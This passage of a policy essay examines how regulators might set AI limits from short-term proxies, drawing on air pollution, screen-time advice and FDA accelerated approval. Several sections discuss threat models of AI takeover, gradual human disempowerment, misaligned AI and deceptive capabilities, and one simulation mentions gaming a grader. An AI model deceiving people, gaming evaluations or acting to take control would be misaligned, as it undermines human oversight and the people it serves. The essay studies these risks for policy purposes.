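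These traits are all proxies, but they relate to superintelligence in different ways. Automating AI research and self-modification are plausibly steps towards it. Help with weapons is dangerous in its own right but doesn't obviously bring superintelligence closer. To justify the ban on automated research, a regulator would need to know how often it leads to something worse, but for weapons it would only need to know whether the system really helps.

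The bill differs most from the companies' policies in not specifying an amount. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which METR could at least try to measure. The bill uses the phrase "greatly accelerate", so a court would have to decide whether a 1.9-fold acceleration qualifies. Reason, which opposes the bill, points out that "automate" has no qualifier at all. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and hack into computers. By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that people are using now.

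The sponsors may not see that as a mistake. If superintelligence would be as dangerous as they believe, it is better for a limit to block many harmless systems than to catch a dangerous one too late. But then the limit works as a ban on most advanced AI, and the list of traits does little to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. The ability to deceive is an extreme example, because almost any system that can write persuasively can write something false.

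In November 2026 Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement and thought it might attract some Republicans. Reason notes that the September bill uses the term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would have to set a limit on acceleration and specify how to measure it. METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

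## Whether such limits understate the long-run risk of AI

A limit based on a short-term proxy will always have some error, however carefully a regulator chooses the proxy and converts it into a limit, because a study of individual users over a few weeks can't show all the effects of years of use across a whole society. The limit could overstate or understate the long-run harm to individual users, though there is more reason to expect an understatement. A proxy measured on users may contain no information about harm to institutions.

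### Small losses that add up

Suppose that researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to use an AI assistant for a month and another 1,000 to go without, then test everyone's judgement without AI. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison:

2.8 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.125 standard deviations

Now suppose that using the assistant makes people lose 0.02 standard deviations a month (an invented figure). The researchers would find a significant difference about 7% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected if the assistant did nothing. To detect the loss reliably within a month, they would need about 39,000 people in each group. With the original 2,000 people, they would have to wait a little over six months.

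If the loss added up steadily for five years, it would reach 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 standard deviations. A typical user would then score below about 88% of non-users.

But people may adapt. If each month's loss is r times the one before, the total after t months is

0.02 × (1 − r^t) ÷ (1 − r)

The table shows what this gives for several rates of adaptation, and for a loss that speeds up.

| Each further month's loss | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
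|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 20% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Shrinks by 10% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Stays the same | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Grows by 2% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 2.28 |

The four cases are identical after a month and differ by a factor of more than 20 after five years. A regulator who multiplied the first month's loss by ten to allow for longer use would get 0.2. That is twice the true figure if the loss shrinks by 20% a month, but a sixth of it if the loss is steady. A bigger one-month trial would measure the 0.02 more precisely but would not show which case applies. A year-long trial with the original 2,000 people would almost certainly detect the steady loss, and would detect the fastest-fading loss about half the time.

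The loss could speed up if using AI made people use it more. Li and colleagues borrow the idea of a reinforcing spiral from media research, in which what people see changes their interests, which then change what they choose to see. Someone who has grown less sure of their own judgement might likewise consult an assistant more often. A trial that fixes everyone's use at ten minutes a day removes this effect, whereas outside the trial people's use would rise along with the harm.

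### Air pollution over days and over years

Air pollution is one of the few hazards for which researchers have measured the same harm over both days and years. In day-to-day studies, they check whether more people in a city die just after dirtier days. In cohort studies, they follow people in several places for years and check whether those who breathe dirtier air die sooner. *Assessment of Deaths Attributable to Air Pollution* (Künzli, Medina and colleagues, 2001) reports that cohort studies attribute 5 to 10 times as many deaths to pollution as day-to-day studies do.

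The day-to-day studies count deaths triggered by a spell of bad air, such as a fatal heart attack in someone whose arteries were already diseased. They miss people who became ill from years of pollution but died when the air was clean. For example, someone whose chronic bronchitis was worsened by polluted air might die of pneumonia caught during a clean week. If both kinds of study were accurate, these missed deaths would be 80% to 90% of the total. More days of data wouldn't help, because a person's exposure over the past 20 years is practically the same today as yesterday, so it can't explain why more people died today than yesterday.

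Short studies of AI have the same gap. Comparing people's loneliness on days when they use a companion chatbot with their loneliness on other days shows the effect of a day's use, but not whether someone who has relied on an assistant for years will make a bad decision when it is switched off.

The size of the gap is uncertain even for air pollution. Places with dirty air differ from cleaner places in other ways, and researchers must reconstruct what people breathed, so the cohort figures contain errors too. Researchers who later estimated both effects in a single population found a gap of only three to four times.

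It is somewhat reassuring that a tenfold margin would cover that whole range and that the day-to-day studies got the direction of the effect right. But both kinds of study counted deaths, so they at least measured the same harm, and epidemiologists could calculate the ratio only because people in different places had breathed different air for years. An equivalent study of AI would need large groups of people who go without it for years, and such groups will be harder to find as more people use it.

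### Effects that a trial cannot show

A randomised trial measures the difference between people who use a product and people who don't, so it can't detect an effect that both groups share equally. Suppose using a chatbot lowers people's trust in strangers by 0.05 standard deviations, and its widespread use lowers everyone's trust by a further 0.3 because nobody can tell who wrote the messages they receive anymore. Users' trust has fallen by 0.35 and non-users' by 0.3, so the trial would measure a harm of 0.05. Researchers would have to compare whole towns or countries to find the rest.

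Trials also usually leave out users' friends and relatives. Ifländer and colleagues point out that when someone turns mainly to a chatbot for emotional support, the people close to them may suffer some of the harm even if they have never used it.

They also suggest that some harms impair a person's ability to notice them. Emotions help determine what people notice, so someone whose feelings a system has gradually reshaped may not notice what they have stopped caring about. A questionnaire would then record no problem. This is a conceptual argument, and nobody has measured how common such a harm is. The argument also needs some outside check, such as reports from relatives, because otherwise a person saying they are fine could never count as evidence that they are.

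### Gradual disempowerment

The largest harm that a test of one user or one model could miss is a slow loss of human influence over society. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. Employers need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, that need disappears, along with much of the reason to keep people content. Decision-makers come under pressure to involve fewer people, and those who resist lose out to those who don't.

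The process would affect the economy, culture and politics at once. People would lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions. AI would produce much of what they read and watch, and might exploit their weaknesses. AI could also run the state as an efficient bureaucracy with little room for democratic participation. Losses in one area could worsen losses in the others, since people without incomes have less political influence, and a government that doesn't depend on them has less reason to protect their incomes.

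Gradual loss of control can happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a risk that arises from many systems and has no single defining event. Much of the effort to manage it would therefore have to happen "downstream", in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. Capability limits apply much earlier, when a developer trains or releases a model. They might slow the loss of control by delaying systems that can replace people, but it could continue even if every model passed its own tests.

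Ordinary measures of performance might improve even as people lose influence. A benefits office that hands its decisions to AI may become faster, cheaper and more accurate, which is what its managers measure. Better early signs might be how often staff overturn the system's decisions, or how much of the government's revenue still comes from taxing wages. Nobody has shown that either one predicts a lasting loss of influence, and staff might overturn few decisions because the decisions are good.

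### Accumulative existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Writers on AI have mostly imagined it as a sudden event caused by a superintelligent system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis and offers an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event that a healthier society could have withstood.

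Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals can easily break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, while years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

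In this account something visibly breaks, whereas in gradual disempowerment institutions may run smoothly the whole time but stop serving people. A regulator would need different early signs for each. A society that was losing resilience might take longer to recover from each small crisis, and observers could track that. This sign would be absent in a country whose courts and ministries were working better every year, even if they had stopped serving people.

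One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. COVID-19 is an awkward example, though, because most of the economies it disrupted recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, since it shows regulators what they need to monitor, and proposes that bodies overseeing different sectors share their data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. That is a reasonable case for monitoring, but it doesn't yet help anyone set a limit, because Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to later work and treats the early warning signs as an open question. Regulators therefore have no threshold value that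 they could divide by ten to get a limit.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include feedback that worsens the decline but none that restrains it. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, which may lead to a reversal or a long political fight.

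Resistance makes a steady slide less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social crisis before such AI exists, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The harm could therefore come sooner than we would predict from a measure of AI capability.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the mechanism. The essay argues that AI may end wages, but people would still own the companies and machines and could tax whatever AI systems earned. They would also choose which culture to consume, and would tend to copy those who were visibly flourishing. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The essay concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument either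 rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue the aims people intended, or end with a small group of people holding most of the power. Its author guesses that either of those outcomes is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that property and taxes protect people only as long as the state enforces them, and that the state may no longer need its citizens. They also doubt that formal power guarantees real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, for example, but he has very little say in how they do it. Critics answer that kings lost much of their power through rebellions and executions, which were obvious to everyone at the time.

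The critics have a good case that total disempowerment needs more explanation than it has received. But which side is right may not matter much for limits based on short-term proxies. A slow concentration of power in a few hands would be terrible for nearly everyone else, and a month-long trial of chatbot users would miss it as easily as it would miss total disempowerment.

### Why the risk may be smaller than it looks

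Short-term proxies can also overstate long-run risk. Early effects can fade as the novelty wears off, as they did with Pinterest's notification badges. People who feel worse after using a product may use it less, which would limit the harm rather than compound it. And a limit based on comparing heavy users with light ones could be too strict if the heavy users were worse off to begin with.

American advice on children's screen time shows how hard it can be to defend a fixed number of hours. The American Academy of Pediatrics used to recommend a limit of two hours a day. Moreno writes in *AAP Policy statement* that this advice was based on evidence about television. In 2016 the Academy dropped the limit for school-age children and teenagers because it had no definitive evidence for any single figure. Moreno, who wrote that policy, notes that harm may not rise steadily with use, and that the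 quality of what children do online matters as well as the quantity.

The Academy still told families to set consistent limits of their own, and offered an online tool to help them plan. In a later trial with 1,520 parent-child pairs, the tool made no difference to how well families engaged with their media rules after two months. Many of the families already had plenty of rules.

In January 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) replaced its earlier guidance with a policy that mainly addresses products designed to keep children engaged for as long as possible. The lead author says these products can disrupt sleep, learning, physical health and mood. The Academy asks companies to turn off autoplay by default and to let users switch off algorithmic feeds. Its technical report, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (2026), describes screen time as "just the tip of the iceberg"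 of families' experience with devices.

The Academy concluded that hours alone were a poor measure of exposure. It didn't find that three or four hours were safe, so this wasn't an admission that the two-hour limit had exaggerated the danger. Two hours may be too strict for a child who is talking to grandparents on a video call, and too lax for one who spends 90 minutes at midnight on a feed built to keep them awake. Raising or lowering the limit wouldn't fix both problems. The same is true of the three-hour intervals in the chatbot laws.

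### Margins, precaution or waiting

One response to this uncertainty is to keep using proxies and add a generous margin. A tenfold factor has been enough for most pesticides, and it would have covered the gap in the air pollution studies. Setting limits this way also protects people now, and a limit that is wrong by a factor of three is usually better than no limit. Li and colleagues take a similar view, proposing reversible safeguards that developers can test while better evidence accumulates. They would ask for more evidence about a lasting personal adviser than about a tool for a single task, and they want stronger evidence of harm before anyone imposes more restrictive measures. But the worst long-run harms from AI may differ in kind from those a margin allows for.

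The case for precaution or outright prohibition is strongest where people couldn't undo the harm. If humanity lost control of its institutions for good, it couldn't learn the right limit from a later study and try again, whereas delaying a technology leaves most of its benefits available later. That is roughly the reasoning behind a ban on superintelligence such as the one Sanders and Casar propose. But some people would miss those benefits, such as those who die of a disease that AI would have helped to cure. Slow, unknown harm is also conceivable for almost any new technology, including mobile phones, so anyone who wants to forbid one in particular needs a specific reason to think that its harm is plausible and permanent.

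Others would wait for evidence of harm before setting limits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the best argument for waiting, although it discusses when to work on the problem rather than when to regulate. If a harm develops slowly, people will understand it much better once it has begun, and they will have more capable AI to help them respond. They will also all want to stop it if it threatens everyone. The essay doesn't extend this argument to AI takeovers or coups, where it may be too late to act by the time the danger is obvious. Another reason to wait is that limits set too early can last for years without good evidence, as the two-hour rule did.

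Waiting allows more harm even when the harm is easy to measure. In the example of the AI assistant, researchers would need about six months to detect the steady loss. If legislators then took two years to act, users would already have lost 0.6 standard deviations, at 0.02 a month for 30 months. With vinyl chloride, the cancer took about 20 years to appear.

People who disagree about these responses differ partly in how much benefit they would give up for safety. But they also disagree about facts:

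| Question | Favours margins | Favours precaution | Favours waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people recover when exposure stops? | Partly | No | Yes |
| Is there an early sign? | Yes, and it predicts the size of the harm | No, or it comes too late | Yes, well before serious harm |
| How does the harm grow? | By a factor that researchers can estimate | It speeds up or passes a point of no return | It levels off |
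| What does a limit cost? | A moderate amount | Little compared with the harm | A lot |

The answers may differ between AI harms, so someone could reasonably favour margins for companion chatbots and precaution for systems that automate AI research. Attachment to a chatbot has early signs, though nobody knows how well they predict dependence. A gradual loss of control over institutions may have no early signs that anyone would recognise in time.

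Recovery is probably the easiest of these questions to investigate soon. Researchers could take an assistant away from people who have used it for a year and measure how many weeks they need to regain their old performance. An institution could similarly run one department without AI for a month. If the staff could no longer do the work, that would be a warning even if every decision the AI had made was correct.

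## Running and revising a limit before the slow harm appears

### Counting cases while exposure grows

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023, and OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If regular use caused some harm after about three years, the cases doctors saw now would come from the user base of late 2023, which was a twelfth the size of today's.

Suppose, with an invented rate, that a year of use by 10,000 people causes one case three years later. Doctors would now see

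100 million ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 cases a year

and by late 2029 they would see 120,000 a year. A regulator who divided today's cases by today's users would get one case a year per 120,000 users, which is twelve times too low.

Stopping all use now would not prevent the cases already on their way. If the number of users grew by a steady percentage, the years of use whose effects have yet to appear add up to about

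3 × (1.2 billion − 0.1 billion) ÷ ln 12 ≈ 1.3 billion

so about 130,000 more people would be harmed even if everyone quit today.

More generally, if exposure grows by a factor of g each year and the harm takes L years to appear, today's cases understate the eventual harm from today's exposure by a factor of g^L. The error shrinks as growth slows. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so for a harm that takes a year to appear, today's cases would reflect a user base about two-thirds the size of today's. Another twelvefold rise would require more people than there are on Earth, although the hours each person spends could still increase.

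A regulator can't assume that the rate of harm has stayed the same. Workers breathed the same vinyl chloride in 1974 as in the 1950s, but today's ChatGPT is a different product from the one available in late 2023. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem even for deliberate experiments, because companies keep changing what they are testing, and a long experiment therefore measures the effect of a series of versions.

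### When nobody measures the outcome anymore

Once a rule lets products through on the proxy alone, people may stop measuring what happens afterwards. Schultzberg gives the example of the AI customer-support agent described earlier, whose developers release a change without a user trial if its offline score improves enough. Before adopting that rule, they have both a score and a trial result for every change, but afterwards they have trial results only for the changes they were unsure about. If the high-scoring changes stop helping customers, the remaining data can look the same as before.

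In a simulation, developers proposed 150 changes per period and aimed to keep the share of useless or harmful releases below 10%. From the seventh period on, the changes with the largest score improvements brought smaller and smaller benefits to customers, as might happen if developers had learned to game the grader. About 19 changes per period still went out without a user trial, and 31% of these were useless or harmful. Monitoring the changes that still had user trials detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs and raised a false alarm in 4.7% of runs before the problem began.

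Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate among the changes nobody checks, so better analysis of those data would not have solved this. In the simulation, picking 40% of the would-be releases at random and testing them on users anyway revealed the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began.

Proxies are especially likely to fail when people have a reason to raise them. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a company finding that engagement at seven days correlates with engagement at sixty. If the company then sends users a notification every seven days, seven-day engagement rises but no longer reflects the habit that made it a good predictor. A company whose product is legal only if it passes a test has an even stronger reason to do something similar.

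Regulators lose information about forbidden products too. If nobody may use a very warm chatbot, nobody finds out whether the ban was necessary.

### Audits, comparison groups and registers

A regulator could copy Schultzberg's remedy by choosing some approved products at random and following their users until the slow harm has had time to appear. The choice has to be random because a company would tend to volunteer its safest product. This audit can detect whether the link between proxy and harm has weakened since the regulator first relied on it.

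Audits of slow harms take a long time, though. In the support-agent example the real outcome is known within a week, but an audit of a harm with a three-year latency couldn't produce a result before late 2029. Schultzberg also points out that the fewer changes are approved using the proxy, the larger the share that needs auditing. A regulator that approved five companion chatbots a year would probably have to audit all five.

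Long-run comparison groups take more effort but give better evidence of cause. A company withholds a change from a random group of users for months or years and compares them with everyone else, which can reveal effects that vary over time. When Facebook limited its notifications to relevant ones, people spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they spent more time there than the comparison group. Stopping the experiment after a few weeks would have led to the wrong conclusion about long-run usage.

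According to Sigerson and colleagues, companies find these groups expensive to maintain and don't like withholding a better product from some of their users, so they tend to reserve the groups for their most important changes. Because companies also stop obviously bad experiments early, the experiments that run for years are unrepresentative.

Comparison groups for AI would also leak, because someone denied one chatbot can open another. If a fraction c of the group does so and gets the same effect from the substitute, the measured difference shrinks by that fraction, and the study needs

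1 ÷ (1 − c)²

times as many people. If half of them switch, that is four times as many. Withholding a single feature, such as memory of earlier conversations, would probably work better than trying to keep people away from chatbots altogether.

Completed experiments can help predict the results of new ones. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) compare the effects of a new change over its first 20 days with those of past experiments over the same period, then use the most similar experiments to predict the effect on day 55. They drew on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. The method needs only the average effect for each day, so AI companies could in principle pool their results without sharing anyone's conversations. But 55 days is far shorter than the years over which slow harm appears, and somebody would first have to run long AI experiments to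 compare against.

A register lists exposed people and how much exposure each had, so that researchers can trace them later. Without one, people can be hard to find, as most of the longest-exposed vinyl chloride workers were in 1974. A register can also pick up harms that nobody thought to ask about at the start, provided those harms are rare in unexposed people.

If an exposure causes ten extra cases of a condition a year in a register of 100,000 people, those cases will stand out if the condition hardly ever occurs otherwise. But if 100 of these people would have developed it that year anyway, chance alone moves the yearly count by about √100, or ten, which is enough to hide the extra cases. Researchers would need about eight times as many people, or eight years of records, to have a good chance of noticing them. Loneliness and poor judgement are much more common than that, so a register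 would be a weak way to look for them. It also couldn't show whether heavy use was the cause, and a list of who confides in a chatbot, and for how long, would do harm if it leaked.

### How accelerated drug approval works

Medicine has the fullest working example of a decision made on a proxy and checked later. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a proxy, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial finds no benefit.

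In June 2020, the FDA approved Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that had grown despite chemotherapy, based on a short-term proxy, tumour shrinkage (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The confirmatory trial randomly assigned 724 such patients to Zepzelca alone, Zepzelca with another drug, or older chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on the older chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval for these patients on 30 September 2026, more than six years after granting it. Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects than chemotherapy, and it keeps a separate approval for patients at an earlier stage of treatment.

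Most accelerated approvals of cancer drugs end better than that, at least formally. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 166 granted from 1992 to 2022, counting each use of a drug separately. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 to regular approvals and withdrawn 30, leaving 34 undecided. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

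But conversion doesn't always mean that a trial has confirmed the benefit patients care about. Only 34 of the 102 converted approvals rested on confirmatory trials that had found longer survival. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) summarises a study by Edward Cliff and colleagues of 46 approvals that had had at least five years for confirmation. The FDA had converted 63% of them, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit.

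This is partly because many confirmatory trials measure another proxy. For 23 of the 38 drugs in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Before and After*, every trial the FDA required measured a proxy. Such a trial may show that the drug still shrinks tumours, but it can't show whether shrinking them helps. In most of the conversions Cliff and colleagues studied, the approved use had also changed, often to patients at an earlier stage of treatment. That can leave it unclear whether the drug works for the patients who were first allowed to take it.

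Early access has nevertheless done a lot of good. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates what older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, gained from 90 accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients got a drug before the approval was confirmed or withdrawn, and they gained roughly 76,000 years of life in total. That averages about five months each, but three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug known to prolong life, and 17% received one for a use that the FDA later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assumed it was for one that prolongs life.

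A regulator who had waited for every confirmatory trial would have kept the useless drugs from patients, but also the three very good ones. Confirming the benefits sooner would have been better still. In Tibau and colleagues' data, conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA gave accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. The gap may be partly because companies start trials earlier for drugs they believe in. Drugs that turned out to prolong life also finished sooner, after 2.2 years against 3.7 for the others, so a long delay suggests that a drug is less likely to prolong life.

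In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval. The agency had already begun to demand this of some companies, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. In January 2025 it said in draft guidance that it "generally intends" to require this, as Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) reports. In a further draft, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency prefers trials that measure a clinical outcome directly where feasible, with proxies as an alternative. The agency also runs *Project Confirm*, a public database that shows which cancer approvals it has confirmed, withdrawn or left open.

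These reforms cover only part of the problem. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a proxy. These approvals don't carry the same duty to confirm the benefit later. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* looked at 392 cancer approvals of all kinds and found that researchers had not yet tested a third of them for an effect on survival.

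### What carries over to AI

A similar system for companion chatbots might let an operator offer a warmer style or longer sessions if the results after a month were good. The operator would already have enrolled people in a longer follow-up, with the measure of dependence fixed in advance, and the permission would lapse on a set date unless the results arrived. The expiry date matters because, as Cliff told AACR, the FDA gives up much of its leverage once it converts an approval. Without an expiry date, the company could keep its permission while the study ran late, and users would bear any harm from the delay.

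The main obstacle to requiring follow-up studies is that American chatbot operators already have users and don't need a regulator's permission to keep them. Drug companies run confirmatory trials because they can't sell the drug without the FDA's permission. Regulators would have to tie chatbot follow-up studies to something operators want, such as an exemption from a time cap.

Chatbots also change much faster than drugs. Zepzelca was the same chemical in 2026 as in 2020, but an operator might replace its chatbot's model several times during a three-year follow-up. The study would have to examine a design choice that carries over from one model to the next, such as how much the chatbot remembers or how much affection it expresses. A large change in that choice would have to count as a new product.

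Much less of this applies to capability limits, because nobody can run a confirmatory trial of a catastrophe. Developers can usefully retest old models with better tools, count attempts at misuse and pay people to attack their safeguards, but these measurements are also proxies. The thresholds in developers' safety policies would therefore have the same weakness as cancer drug approvals that the FDA confirmed using tumour shrinkage.

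Open models, whose parameters anyone may download, are also harder to withdraw. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off a feature or block a use within hours. It can't recall copies of an open model from other people's machines, and the owners of those machines can retrain the copies to remove the safeguards. A hosted model's safety buffer only has to last until the next test, but an open model's has to cover everything people will ever learn to do with the model, and nobody knows how much that is.

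A developer could offer the model on its own servers for a year, watch for misuse, and release the parameters afterwards if it finds little. That would delay researchers and small companies who need their own copy, and it would reveal only the kinds of misuse that people think of within the year. Some of the risk also shrinks with time, because an old open model adds little once everyone, including defenders, has much better ones. The risk from weapons shrinks less, because a model that can help someone make one keeps that ability when a newer model comes out.

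A permanent loss of human control would be worse still, because it would leave nobody able to revise the limit.

### Starting strict or starting loose

A regulator who expects to revise a limit can begin with a strict one and relax it, or begin with a loose one and tighten it. Suppose there is a probability p that a product is harmful on balance. If it is, unrestricted use does net harm H each year. If it isn't, a strict limit costs people benefits B each year. It takes D years to learn the truth and change the rule, and after a late tightening the harm continues for another K years. The expected costs are then:

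starting loose: p × H × (D + K)

starting strict: (1 − p) × B × D

Suppose a loose limit has a 10% chance of causing harm, each year of harm would be four times as large as a year's benefit, and the regulator needs five years to find out. If the harm stops as soon as the regulator tightens the limit, the expected loss is 0.1 × 4 × 5 = 2 years' worth of benefits from starting loose and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from starting strict, so starting loose is better. If the harm persists for 20 years after the tightening, the expected loss from starting loose is 0.1 × 4 × 25 = 10, and starting strict is better. If the harm is permanent, the loss has no upper limit, so even a small probability can justify a strict start, provided there is some specific reason to believe in it.

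The formula treats the harm as constant, but with a fast-growing product most of it comes late in the waiting period, when the product has the most users. That favours a strict start. But D may be much longer under a strict limit, because no evidence accumulates if nobody is exposed. A regulator who starts strict therefore needs to let some informed volunteers exceed the limit and monitor them for harm. This isn't an option where the possible harm is a global catastrophe.

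Limits also tend to stay where they are first set, as most of OSHA's have. Companies that profit from a loose limit will resist tightening it, as the makers of vinyl chloride did. Under a strict limit, the same companies have a reason to pay for studies that might justify relaxing it, so a limit that is too strict may attract more research than one that is too loose. But that research depends on someone with money wanting the limit changed. If a strict cap on companion chatbots deprived isolated people of something that helped them, they would be poorly placed to campaign against it.

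The starting point also decides who has to prove what. Under a strict limit the developer must show that its product is safe. No study can rule out harm completely, so the regulator has to say how much would be acceptable. If researchers follow n people and none of them suffers the harm, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about

3 ÷ n

To rule out a rate of harm above one in 10,000, a company would have to follow 30,000 people for as long as the harm takes to appear and find no cases. A company with a billion users could do that, but a start-up probably couldn't, so starting with a strict limit may protect the largest companies from competition.

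Under a loose limit, regulators or injured users have to prove harm, usually with much less money than the company and without access to its records. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, the company pays for the confirmatory trial, but the FDA has to act if the trial fails or never finishes. A regulator of AI use could divide the work the same way and also choose the outcome measure, so that a company couldn't confirm one proxy with another.
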